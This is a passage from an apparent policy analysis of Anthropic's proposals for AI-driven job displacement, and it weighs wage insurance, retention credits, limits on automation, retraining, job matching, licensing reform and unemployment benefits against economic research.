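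| Half of the gap, up to $10,000 in total, as in the trade program | $10,000 | $15 billion |

These costs don't account for any savings on benefits or gains in tax. Even $75 billion is only about a quarter of 1% of US GDP, so Amodei's claim that the country could afford generous help is reasonable. The stronger argument against paying the whole gap is that it would weaken people's incentive to find a better job.

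### When there are too few lower-paid jobs

Wage insurance helps only people who can find another job. It still seems to have worked when jobs were scarce. Many of the workers in the US study lost their jobs while national unemployment was near 10%, the threshold for Tier 2, and the effects were about the same in counties with high and low unemployment.

But a program that helps a few people in a weak labor market may not help everyone in it. If ten people are competing for five jobs, insuring one of them improves that person's chances and reduces the others'. Insuring all ten makes them search harder, but there may still be only five jobs. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that such effects would matter in a much larger program.

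In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, jobs exist, but most are outside knowledge work, and displaced office workers struggle to get them. Wage insurance could make an analyst more willing to start again as an apprentice electrician, but it would not provide the training. In the US study, it did not lead more people to change industry.

The two-year limit on payments suits workers whose pay will recover, so it becomes a bigger problem if the job losses last and workers' skills permanently lose value. A worker might also lose a second job to AI, with pay falling from $70,000 to $45,000 and then to $35,000, and the government would have to decide which of the earlier wages to insure. If AI could do every task more cheaply than people, there would be no lower-paid job to supplement. Wage insurance pays only people who have a job, so it is probably one of the measures that Anthropic expects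 to phase out as Tier 3 approaches.

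## Tax credits for keeping workers, and rules on the pace of displacement

A retention tax credit cuts taxes for employers that keep workers they might otherwise lay off. It is meant to save jobs, whereas wage insurance helps people who have already lost theirs. Anthropic proposes the credit for Tier 1. Governments could also limit how fast firms displace workers, which Anthropic would support if unemployment reached about 10%.

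### What the credit would reward

In the essay, Amodei asks only for tax incentives that discourage layoffs. Anthropic's Framework proposes a narrower version, with credits lasting several years for companies that, when they adopt AI, keep workers and move them into "substantially different roles". For example, an insurer that buys an AI system to process claims could get the credit for retraining a claims clerk to visit customers after a flood, but not for keeping the clerk in the same job with little to do.

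The narrower version would give firms less reason to preserve jobs that AI already does better. But it would go only to firms that adopt AI, so it would make adoption cheaper. It might slow layoffs at those firms while speeding up the spread of AI, which would benefit a company that sells AI.

Amodei thinks the productivity gains make such inefficiency worth accepting. Those gains could make the credit affordable, but they don't make it good value, because the economy would get most of them without the credit and the government could spend the same money on wage insurance or training. The credit is easier to justify if it gives people time to find new work before they drop out of the labor force, since later spending may not bring them back.

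### The cost of each job saved

A government can't tell which workers a firm would have laid off, so it pays a retention tax credit for many jobs that were safe anyway. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers and would have dismissed 100 of them. A credit of $5,000 for every worker costs $5 million. Even if the credit saves all 100 jobs, the government spends $50,000 per job saved.

The credit may not save all 100 jobs. If a worker costs $70,000 a year and would bring in $60,000 in a new role, the firm loses $10,000 by keeping them, and a $5,000 credit wouldn't change its decision. Suppose the losses on the 100 workers range evenly from zero to $20,000. The credit then saves only the 25 jobs on which the firm would lose less than $5,000, at a cost of $200,000 per job. A $20,000 credit would save all 100 but would cost $20 million, again $200,000 per job.

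A firm's owners can spend or invest the money they receive for jobs that were already safe, so the economy loses only through the harm that the extra taxes do. But the government has less left for people who lose their jobs despite the credit.

Anthropic's condition about new roles could make the credit much cheaper. If the firm moves 150 people into new roles, including the 100 it would have dismissed, a credit of $5,000 per person costs $750,000, or $7,500 per job saved. But the condition works only if tax officials can tell a new role from a new job title. Firms would have a strong incentive to rename jobs, and a clerk whose work had gradually changed might not qualify.

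### Short-time work and the pandemic credit

Under short-time work, a firm cuts its workers' hours in a downturn instead of dismissing some of them, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Anthropic cites a 2023 study by Giupponi and Landais as evidence that such support can preserve employment during shocks but can also prop up low-productivity firms.

Both effects come from keeping workers at firms that don't need them. In a recession, orders may recover, and the firm avoids the expense of hiring and training new people. But if AI has taken over the work, the job will not come back, and the subsidy may only delay a worker's move to a firm that needs them. The evidence from short-time work therefore supports a credit more strongly for a temporary shock than for lasting displacement.

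The closest American precedent is the Employee Retention Credit, which the government offered during the pandemic to employers that kept staff on the payroll. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of fraud, citing a 2023 article by Beebe for Rice University's Baker Institute with a title about the "widespread fraud" the program inspired. Firms could claim the pandemic credit if a government order had disrupted their business or their revenue had fallen sharply, and officials could check both against records. Checking whether AI had changed a person's role would be harder. Anthropic also warns of noncompliance, citing a 2003 government report on the law that requires employers to give notice of mass layoffs.

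### Why firms might automate too fast

Anthropic also cites two economic papers to show that retention credits can reduce the harm to displaced workers. Both papers are about taxing automation, which raises money and discourages firms from automating. A retention credit costs the government money and makes automation no less attractive to firms, and possibly more so. The papers therefore support slowing automation better than they support the credit.

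In *Inefficient Automation* (2024), Beraja and Zorzi find that even a government that puts no value on equality should slow automation when displaced workers cannot borrow enough. Suppose automation cuts a worker's income from $50,000 to $30,000 for the three years it takes to get established in a new occupation. The worker would like to borrow against later earnings, but no bank will lend enough, so an extra dollar is worth much more to the worker during those three years than afterward. Firms ignore this and weigh present against future profits at the market interest rate, so they automate too much.

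They then fit a model to US data, including wages by occupation since 1980. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

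The overall gain is 0.20%. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4%, so its size depends heavily on the details of the model. But replacing the tax with wage supplements would be expensive. The government would have to pay the average displaced worker about $20,000 to provide the same benefit, and the total would be orders of magnitude more than the budget of the trade program that included wage insurance.

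In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) argue for a temporary tax on automation because people can't insure themselves against the automation of their occupation, they are slow to move to new ones, and the government can't easily identify them to compensate them. If it could, compensating them would be better than taxing automation. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that US workers left disrupted routine jobs at a rate of only 2.7% a year, so about half would still be there after 25 years. They calculate that the best policy for those workers would have been a 7.5–10% tax on automation from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterward.

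AI could make the problem much worse. If it disrupted an occupation within five years, as in Amodei's forecast, then at that rate only about one worker in eight would have moved in time. But both papers study changes that took decades, so their tax rates may not suit AI.

Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slowing technological progress itself. A modest tax on automation mostly stops the kinds that are barely worthwhile, while a delay also stops the most valuable ones. Suppose an AI system costs $50,000 a year and could replace a worker who costs $52,000. A 10% tax raises the system's cost to $55,000, so the worker keeps the job and the economy loses a saving of only $2,000. If the system cost $10,000, the firm would buy it despite the tax, but delaying the technology would forgo the $42,000 saving.

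### A queue for retraining

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), which is newer than the Framework, makes the most direct argument about speed. It compares two transitions that eventually automate the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in one, and 4.4 years in the other. Retraining capacity, which depends on instructors and places, is the same in both and equals the highest rate of displacement in the slower transition, about 2.6% of the workforce a year. In the faster one, displacement reaches about 3.3 times that rate, and a queue for retraining builds up.

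Let *x* be the number of people who would finish retraining each year without crowding, divided by capacity. Crowding reduces each person's chance of finishing to this fraction of its normal level:

(1 − *e*^(−*x*)) / *x*

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The fraction is 63% when *x* is 1 and 32% when *x* is 3. As the wait gets longer, more people retire early or claim disability benefits. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force and stay out rises from 8% in the slower transition to 26% in the faster one. The 8% reflects data on displaced workers, and the 26% is the model's result.

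The market failure here is congestion. A firm that lays someone off makes other displaced workers wait longer, but doesn't pay for the delay. More retraining capacity would also help, though Levy Yeyati notes that governments and firms can't add it instantly.

### Steering AI instead of slowing it

Anthropic cites Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), *Steering Technological Progress*, to support its claim that governments should steer or sequence the rollout of a disruptive technology. Korinek and Stiglitz mainly study which innovations to encourage rather than how quickly firms should adopt them. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with AI assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks.

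The basic argument for steering technology doesn't depend on a market failure. In the main model of an earlier draft, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) show that firms choose the technology that produces the most, and that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. The government still has a reason to steer because it can't transfer enough money to the losers, so it favors technologies that raise their wages, even if output falls. The draft also studies market failures. Firms give too little weight to the meaning and social contact people get from work, and they may choose a less efficient technology because it makes workers easier to replace and so weakens their bargaining power.

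The 2026 paper finds that steering is more valuable when safety nets are less efficient. As technology reduces the value of labor, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a critical threshold it becomes less useful and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. This supports designing AI to help workers, but only weakly supports limiting its pace.

### Limits at 10% unemployment

At Tier 2 levels of disruption, Anthropic would support "regulations and incentives at the firm level that manage the pace of displacement". This proposal appears in the Framework's introduction, but the list of Tier 2 measures doesn't address it. Anthropic doesn't say whether a rule would cap layoffs, require firms to retrain people first or charge firms for each job they cut. It wants the rule to apply uniformly "across the field", which could mean all employers, all AI developers or both.

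The research suggests acting before unemployment reaches 10%. Beraja and Zorzi's tax starts immediately and reduces investment in automation most in the first decade. In Levy Yeyati's model, one more worker displaced at the peak of the slower transition costs others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. One more displaced five years later costs them 0.46 years, though part of the difference comes from discounting later losses. If a government waits for 10% unemployment, many of the people it wants to protect will already be in the queue. But with unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, an early limit could hold back useful technology to prevent job losses that would not have happened anyway.

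### Why one firm can't slow down alone

Anthropic argues that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that voluntary restraint also fails because displaced workers are customers, so each layoff reduces the sales of every firm in the market.

Suppose, as in the paper's illustrative figures, that a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it, so automating it saves the firm $70. The displaced worker replaces 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in this market, so sales fall by $35. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates keeps the whole $70 saving and loses only $3.50 in sales. It therefore automates every task that costs less than $66.50 to integrate into its business, but the ten firms together would earn the most if each stopped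 at $35. When integration costs rise steadily from task to task, each firm automates 1.9 times as much as would maximize their combined earnings.

An agreement to limit automation would not last, because each firm would earn more by breaking it whatever the others did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would solve the problem, but basic income and taxes on profits would not, because they don't change what a firm gains from automating one more task.

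The result depends on other spending not making up for what displaced workers stop spending. In the basic model, firm owners buy nothing in the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem remains when owners spend some of their profits there, but shrinks as more of the workers' lost income is replaced. Generous unemployment benefits would therefore weaken this case for a limit.

### How firms could get around a limit

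A uniform rule would be hard to enforce. Most of the change in the payroll data has come from firms hiring fewer young people, so a cap on layoffs would miss much of it. A cap on any reduction in staff would cover jobs left unfilled, but it would also penalize a firm that shrank because it was losing customers.

Start-ups are an even bigger gap. Amodei expects companies with few staff to replace established ones that adopt AI slowly. Such a start-up could put thousands of people at other companies out of work without dismissing anyone. Even if the rule covered every employer, it would favor start-ups over companies that already have workers to protect, whereas a levy on AI use would apply to both.

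Foreign firms would not have to obey a US rule. This matters little for hospitals, but customers of software companies and call centers could switch to a cheaper foreign supplier that had automated freely, and the US would lose the jobs anyway. In principle, the government could tax the imports. Lehr and Restrepo treat trade much like automation and calculate that a temporary tax of 5–10% on Chinese imports would have been justified in the 1990s. But customs officers can inspect shipped goods far more easily than they can find out whether a person or an AI wrote software abroad.

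### How much output a limit would cost

In Levy Yeyati's model, the faster transition brings the productivity gains earlier but leaves more people out of work. The faster transition raises total output only if full adoption makes labor at least 12.0% more productive than at the start. The threshold is 7.2% if the value people get from time outside work also counts.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, far above both thresholds. In the variant where AI replaces workers just as aggressively but is less productive, GDP is only 7.2% higher, so faster adoption would at best break even. The comparison is rough and makes fast adoption look better than it should, because GDP includes output from extra investment while Levy Yeyati subtracts the cost of that investment.

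If Amodei is right that growth will be very fast, limiting the pace of displacement could cost the economy more than it saves, even though a quarter of displaced workers might leave the labor force. A government could probably help these workers more cheaply by taxing some of the growth and paying them directly. The economic case for a limit is stronger if he is right about job losses but wrong about growth.

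### Brakes that states have already adopted

*Getting to all-of-the-above*, a 2026 report from the Brookings Institution, divides responses to AI into four groups. Brakes slow the automation of jobs without discouraging AI use in general, and steers influence the choices of employers and workers. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance, reduce hardship, and shifts change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth AI creates. Under this scheme, Anthropic's pacing rules would count as brakes and its retention credits as steers.

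Some state laws already limit the replacement of workers with AI. In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California defines community college faculty as human, and several states require human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as whether to grant a health insurance benefit. Other state bills would require employers to assess the effects of automation before introducing it.

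These laws are easier to enforce than a limit on the pace of displacement, since an inspector can check whether a therapist is human. But they protect particular professions, often for consumer safety, and do little for the junior analysts and programmers in Amodei's forecast. Unlike the taxes in the economic research, they also don't phase out as workers move to new jobs. Unions can also negotiate limits on AI, as Hollywood screenwriters did in 2023. But Brookings notes that fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

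### Which early measures could do harm

Anthropic promises to flag measures that, if job losses last, could do harm by tying income to employment, but it flags none in the Framework. The retention credit is the most likely candidate, because it helps only people who already have a job and the money goes to their employer. Wage insurance also requires a job, but Anthropic would expand it in Tier 3, with higher caps and longer payments.

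The worker in the earlier example costs $70,000 and brings in $60,000. If AI keeps improving and the value of the work falls by $10,000 a year, the credit needed to save the job rises from $10,000 in the first year to $40,000 in the fourth. Over those four years, the government pays the firm $100,000, and the worker gains experience that is losing its value. If the credits expire for many firms at once, the postponed layoffs could also come at once.

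In a temporary shock, the gap would close and the firm would no longer need the credit. A government may not know at first whether a shock is temporary, so it could announce from the start that the credit will shrink each year. That would give firms time to adjust without committing the government to supporting jobs that never become viable again. Anthropic proposes credits lasting several years but doesn't say how they should end.

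## Training grants, job matching and licensing reform

Three other Tier 1 measures are meant to move people into different work when their old jobs aren't coming back. Training grants would pay for courses in skills employers currently need. Job matching would use AI to connect people with suitable openings. Licensing reform would make it easier to enter occupations that require government permission, such as nursing or hairdressing.

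Training grants, job matching and licensing reform all assume that suitable jobs exist and that workers need help reaching them. Amodei makes the same assumption in the Bloomberg interview, where he says the economy will grow so much that there will probably be places for people to go, and "it's just a matter of finding them fast enough". Anthropic is less sure, warning in the Framework that if AI can replace human labor across most of the economy, retraining and matching may fail to restore full employment.

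"Policy on the AI Exponential" lists training grants among the measures whose costs governments should readily accept. But in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei calls himself "a little skeptical of retraining programs", though he would still "throw them in the mix". The two statements are compatible, since a cheap measure can be worth trying even if it will probably do little. He doesn't explain his doubts, but the record of government retraining gives some grounds for them.

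### The record of general retraining

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 created a large federal program for people on low incomes. Bloom, Orr and colleagues (1997) evaluated it with an experiment on 21,000 people in 16 areas. Some could enroll immediately, while a control group had to wait 18 months. *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, tracked both groups' earnings for five years. Adults who could enroll earned about $300 to $600 a year more than the control group, but by the fifth year the difference was no longer statistically significant. People under 22 had no significant gain in any year.

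The adults' gains may nevertheless have lasted. In the fifth year, women who could enroll earned about $6,600, compared with $6,200 in the control group. This gap was similar to those of earlier years, but the experiment couldn't rule out chance as the cause. The training cost about $2,400 per participant, so five years of such gains may have roughly covered the cost, but they would not make up for losing a professional salary.

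A later experiment found no earnings gain from access to funded training. Mathematica, a research firm, tested programs under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 by randomly dividing over 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas into three groups. The first group could use only the basic services that government job centers offer everyone. The second could also get staff help, such as career counseling, and the third could get staff help and apply for funded training. Over the next 30 months, the third group earned no more than the second.

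However, the experiment barely tested the effect of training, because many people in the second group found other ways to pay for courses. Half of the third group enrolled in training, but so did 41% of the second. Even if training raised the earnings of the additional 9% by 10%, the third group's average earnings would rise by less than 1%, too little for the experiment to detect.

The U.S. Department of Labor's report on the experiment found that about one in five people in the third group who started a course dropped out. Of those who trained for a specific occupation, only 41% found a job in it.

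Anthropic also cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Card, Kluve and Weber, which combined more than 200 studies of training and other employment programs. Average effects were close to zero at first but became more positive two to three years after people finished, with larger gains from programs that built skills. The 30-month follow-up may therefore have ended too early to capture the full benefit, although payroll records covering over two years after a typical trainee finished showed little sign of a benefit.

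### Training for jobs that employers need to fill

Anthropic wants grants to go to sectoral programs, which work with employers in a growing local industry, train people for its jobs and help them get hired. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations of such programs, covering 6,465 people, mostly with low incomes and no college degree.

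| Evaluation | Training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | Usually weeks or months, in fields such as IT, health care and manufacturing | 14% | 12% after about six years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Three established programs, in fields including IT and health care | 29% | No later results |
| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, for ages 18 to 24 | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
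| Project Quest | One to three years of health care courses at community colleges | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | 15% in year 11 |

These gains came mainly from better-paid jobs. In the second and third years of WorkAdvance, participants worked in 5% more quarters than the control group but earned 13% more. The program also raised the share of people whose latest job was in the target industry from 21% to 45%.

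These programs work partly because employers provide too little training in skills that workers can take elsewhere. A hospital that spends $5,000 training a technician may lose the technician to a competitor a year later. Low-paid workers often can't afford the course themselves, so a program that pays for it gives them training they might otherwise miss. Program staff also vouch for applicants whom employers might otherwise overlook. Two WorkAdvance providers initially focused on placing people in jobs before training them, but later put more emphasis on training them first. Katz and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that the training itself mattered, as well as the help with finding a job.

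The choice of industry matters too. Per Scholas, which taught IT in New York, raised earnings by 31% in the second and third years. St. Nick's Alliance, which trained people in the same city for pest control and environmental cleanup, had almost no effect on earnings. Its graduates were more likely to work in those fields, but the jobs paid about the same as the ones they would otherwise have had.

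Sectoral programs may also look better than general retraining partly because researchers could test them better. At Per Scholas, 54% of participants earned a relevant credential, compared with 8% of the control group. The difference was much smaller for general retraining, where 50% of participants enrolled in training, compared with 41% of the control group.

### Limits on expanding it

Providers admitted only people who passed their screening, which could include reading and math tests, interviews and a drug test. The control group passed the same screening, so this doesn't bias the results, but people who would have failed it might gain less from the training. Skilled providers are also scarce. Per Scholas had years of experience in this kind of training, and a new organization with a grant might not match it.

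Money is a smaller obstacle. WorkAdvance cost about $4,500 to $7,500 more per person than the services the control group used, and Per Scholas participants earned almost $29,000 more over five years. Training 6 million displaced workers at that cost would take $27 billion to $45 billion, around 0.1% of US GDP. But 6 million is more than 900 times the number of people in the four evaluations combined. If most of these workers trained for the same few occupations, the extra competition for jobs would also push down pay.

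AI creates a further problem because the most successful WorkAdvance provider, Per Scholas, taught IT, and computer occupations are among those most exposed to AI. Per Scholas has adapted before, but it had years to move from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills in the 2010s. AI could make a course obsolete before its first students finish.

Sectoral programs can help a cashier get a first technical job, but they may have little to offer someone who has just lost a better one. WorkAdvance counted any job paying more than $15 an hour, or about $31,000 a year, as higher-wage employment. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is far below the $70,000 salary of the analyst in the wage insurance example.

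### Retraining workers exposed to AI

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses records of federally funded training from 2012 to 2024 to compare people who trained with similar people who received only job search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024.

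Most of the gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and less came from learning skills that complement it. Grants should therefore pay for changing occupations as well as for courses in using AI, the skill Anthropic's own fellowship program teaches.

A gain of $12,000 a year is very large, but this was not a randomized experiment. People who chose to train may have been more ambitious than those who only wanted help finding a job, and matching them on their records can't fully correct for that. The most common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025), so the result is weaker evidence about junior lawyers and consultants. The data also end in 2024, and trainees from exposed occupations had not necessarily lost their jobs to AI.

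Many workers exposed to AI may be able to change jobs without much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores occupations by characteristics that help people change jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median scores. The other 10.6 million are a more sensible priority for grants. But the scores measure how well people could handle a job change, and that ability is of limited use if few employers are hiring.

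### Training at work and the tax code

Governments can also pay employers to do the training. In its October 2025 article, Anthropic described a proposal by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass to give employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position. The money would come from existing higher education subsidies. Employers know which skills they need, so fewer trainees might end up without a relevant job. But, as with retention credits, some firms would collect the money for training they had already planned. Katz and colleagues warn that training tailored too closely to one employer could strengthen that employer's power over wages. Requiring an industry-recognized credential would reduce this risk.

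Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argues that US tax law favors buying machines over training people. A firm can deduct the full cost of an AI system from its taxable income in the year of purchase, but faces restrictions on deducting the cost of training. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable firm pays $79,000 after tax for a $100,000 AI system, but would pay the full $100,000 for training it couldn't deduct.

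Sharfuddin would let firms deduct all job-related training immediately and would remove the $5,250 annual limit on tax-free educational assistance from employers. If an insurer paid $15,000 for a claims clerk to train as a nurse, the $9,750 above the limit could count as taxable pay. At a 20% tax rate, the clerk would owe $1,950 before the course had raised their income.

Equal treatment is a reasonable goal, but it would probably have a modest effect. Firms can already deduct the wages they pay people during training, which are often a large part of the cost. A tax deduction also doesn't reduce the risk that a trained worker leaves for a competitor. And if an AI system saves a firm far more than a retrained worker would bring in, the firm will buy it under either set of rules.

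### Job matching by software and by people

Anthropic's job matching proposal includes AI platforms that recommend jobs based on people's skills, and digital records of qualifications and work history that workers can show to employers. The experiments it cites mostly found small effects.

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) invited about 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for jobs on a specially built website once a week for 12 weeks. For half of them, the website suggested other occupations that might suit them. This group considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially those who had previously searched narrowly. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether more of them found work.

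Two much larger experiments did measure employment. In a French experiment with about 1.2 million job seekers, Behaghel and colleagues (2025) tested directing people toward workplaces that were likely to be hiring. Women became 2% more likely to find a job. In Sweden, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) tested personalized recommendations on the country's largest online job board, which raised employment by 0.6% over six months. If 500 of every 1,000 job seekers would have been employed anyway, a 0.6% increase means three more people with jobs. Since another recommendation costs almost nothing, even this small effect can be worthwhile, but it would do little to offset mass displacement.

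Help from people seems to do more. In the Workforce Investment Act experiment, access to staff help raised earnings by 7% according to payroll records and 20% according to surveys. The lower figure is more reliable because it covers everyone in the experiment and doesn't depend on people's memories. Even using that figure, the benefits to society exceeded the costs by about $3,000 per person. Yet people with access to this help averaged only 27 more minutes of one-on-one assistance, along with more workshops and skills assessments.

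Anthropic cites this experiment but places career counseling in Tier 2, among the responses to 10% unemployment. Counseling would fit better in Tier 1 because it costs little, the evidence for it is stronger than for matching software, and job centers would need time to hire and train counselors before a crisis.

Job search assistance also helps workers as a whole less when jobs are scarce. Katz and colleagues describe a French experiment by Crépon and colleagues (2013) in which the gains to young job seekers who received help came partly at the expense of others where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Software could reduce this problem by steering people away from crowded occupations, but only if other occupations have openings.

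### Licensing and safety

About 24% of US workers hold a license or certification. Anthropic wants the federal government to fund states that make licensed occupations easier to enter, for example by recognizing licenses from other states or shortening the required training.

On licensing, "Policy on the AI Exponential" relies on a 2023 paper by Kleiner and Soltas, who studied occupations that some states license more heavily than others. They found that licensing raised wages but reduced employment. Prices rose, but customers also valued the licensed service more, which offset about 80% of the increase. Higher wages offset only about 60% of what workers spent on the required training. Licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of that loss.

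The main objection to reform is safety. Patients can't easily judge whether a nurse is competent, and a mistake can kill them. Kleiner and Soltas count quality as a benefit, but they measure it by what customers will pay, which may leave out dangers that customers can't see. Their results also come from occupations that some states license and others don't. Every state licenses doctors and nurses, so the paper is weak evidence for loosening the rules where mistakes are most dangerous.

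Anthropic tries to meet this objection by keeping the rules on what licensed workers may do and who supervises them. Those rules limit the harm an inexperienced worker could cause, but shorter training could still leave new workers less competent. Recognizing other states' licenses is safer because the people who hold them have already qualified, but it would not help an office worker who has never held a license. That worker would benefit most from shorter training, which carries more risk.

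## Unemployment benefits, basic income and the value of work

People who can't find another job still need an income, however good the training and job matching are. Anthropic's Framework would first extend their unemployment insurance, then add monthly payments for people the insurance doesn't reach. If displacement lasted for years, benefits would move toward the same amount for everyone, and a universal basic income might follow. Amodei writes that long-term income support will "likely be necessary" if job loss is large and permanent, but Anthropic lists basic income only as an option to study.

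### When benefits should last longer

Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The federal Extended Benefits program, which dates from 1970, adds 13 or 20 weeks in states with high unemployment. Anthropic objects that the extra weeks can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states.

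Another weakness of the program would matter most if jobs did not come back. Under one version of the rules, a state qualifies when its unemployment rate is at least 6.5% and at least 1.1 times what it was one or two years earlier. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 10% and stays there. After two years, the rate is no higher than it was one or two years earlier, so the extra weeks of benefits end even though unemployment is still 10%. Congress faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis and temporarily let states compare the rate with three years earlier. The Senate Democrats' October bill avoids the problem by using a fixed threshold of 8.5%.

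Longer benefits also depend on computer systems that can change payments quickly. In 2020, many states could not calculate a separate supplement for each worker, so Congress added the same $600 a week to everyone's benefits. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) calculated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned in their old jobs. The GAO later estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits went to fraud.

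### Do longer benefits keep people out of work?

The usual objection to unemployment benefits is that people search less hard for work while receiving them. Anthropic replies that extended benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic, and that they helped families keep up essential spending.

The effect of longer benefits on unemployment is hard to measure because benefits last longest where unemployment is already high. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) avoids this problem by using errors in early unemployment figures. If a state's first estimate was too high, the state could get extra weeks of benefits that the corrected figure would not have justified. These accidental extensions had little effect on unemployment. The paper estimates that the extensions after 2008, which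 let benefits last up to 99 weeks, raised the national unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Hagedorn and colleagues (2013) compared neighboring counties in different states and argued instead that the benefit extensions explained most of the persistent rise in unemployment. The study of data errors is more convincing, because a statistical error is unlikely to affect hiring except through benefits, while neighboring states can differ in many other ways.

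Ganong and colleagues (2021) found in *Micro and Macro Disincentive Effects of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* that even the large pandemic supplements did little to slow people's return to work. But many employers had shut and many people feared infection, so the same payments might have a larger effect in normal times. If someone searches less when jobs are plentiful, a job may go unfilled, but when jobs are scarce, another applicant will probably take it. This is a good reason to lengthen benefits when unemployment rises and shorten them when it falls.

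Using bank account records, Ganong and Noel (2019) found in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* that families' spending fell by about 6% when people lost their jobs and by another 12% when their unemployment benefits ended. Families knew roughly when their benefits would end but had not saved enough. Ganong and Noel calculated that extending benefits steadies families' spending four times as much as raising the weekly amount.

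In *Scraping By* (2017), Rothstein and Valletta found that households lost about a third of their remaining income when their unemployment benefits ended, and that food stamps and similar programs replaced only a small part of that loss. The share of these families in poverty nearly doubled.

### People the insurance doesn't reach

In a typical month, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive unemployment insurance. Some of the rest have used up their benefits, and others do not qualify because they quit, worked for themselves or have never had a job. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) calls the American safety net for the jobless "especially stingy". In *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, Monroe (2026) urges policymakers to prepare for AI by investing in programs that make workers more economically resilient.

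Anthropic proposes a monthly payment called basic needs relief, meant to cover food, housing and health care. At Tier 2 levels of disruption, it would go to displaced workers who have used up their unemployment insurance and to new workers who can show that they have looked for a job for some time without success. At Tier 3, Anthropic would extend it to people who work less than they want to and to anyone who never qualified for unemployment insurance.

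This is the only income support in the first two tiers designed for graduates whom firms no longer hire, who appear worst affected in the Stanford payroll data. But they would get nothing until unemployment reached about 10%. Relief for new workers could reasonably start earlier, since firms are hiring fewer of them even though overall unemployment has not risen.

Anthropic does not say how large the payment would be, how long it would last or how long people would have to search first. If 3 million people received $1,500 a month, the payments would cost $54 billion a year, less than 0.2% of GDP. Checking eligibility may be harder than finding the money. During the pandemic, the government created a separate program for the self-employed and others outside the unemployment insurance system, and at first it let applicants vouch for their own lost income. This sped up payments but made fraud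 easy. A graduate's job search leaves a better record than a freelancer's lost income, though someone can send out many applications without wanting any of the jobs.

Hertel-Fernandez proposes having labor unions provide unemployment benefits and retraining, which would also bring workers into contact with unions. Unions in several Nordic countries already have a role in unemployment insurance. American unions have few private-sector members, so most would have to build this capacity from very little, which would be difficult during a crisis.

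### Why benefits would stop following past wages

Unemployment insurance pays people in proportion to their old wages, up to a limit. This makes sense for someone who will soon earn a similar wage again and has a mortgage based on that income. Anthropic argues that wage-based benefits become harder to justify, on grounds of both fairness and cost, when displacement lasts for years. It proposes moving benefits toward a common floor as extensions get longer.

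Suppose AI displaces an analyst who earned $70,000 a year and a cashier who earned $30,000, and the government replaces half of their wages. The analyst gets $35,000 a year and the cashier $15,000. If AI can do both jobs five years later, the analyst's old salary no longer indicates what either of them could earn, but the analyst still gets $20,000 a year more. A floor of $18,000 each would cost the government $36,000 a year instead of $50,000. For another $18,000, it could also support a graduate who had never had a job and would get nothing from a benefit based on past wages.

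The analyst would lose a lot under this arrangement and might have to sell a house. A gradual transition would allow time for the sale, but Anthropic does not specify the floor's level or a timetable for reaching it. The floor might also weaken political support for the program, because middle-class workers would get less from it than they do from insurance.

### From a floor to a basic income

An income floor paid only to jobless people discourages them from taking low-paid work. If the floor is $12,000 a year, someone who takes a part-time job for $14,000 and loses the whole benefit is only $2,000 better off. Anthropic's plan to include people who work too few hours would reduce this problem, but the plan would need a rule for lowering the payment as they earn more.

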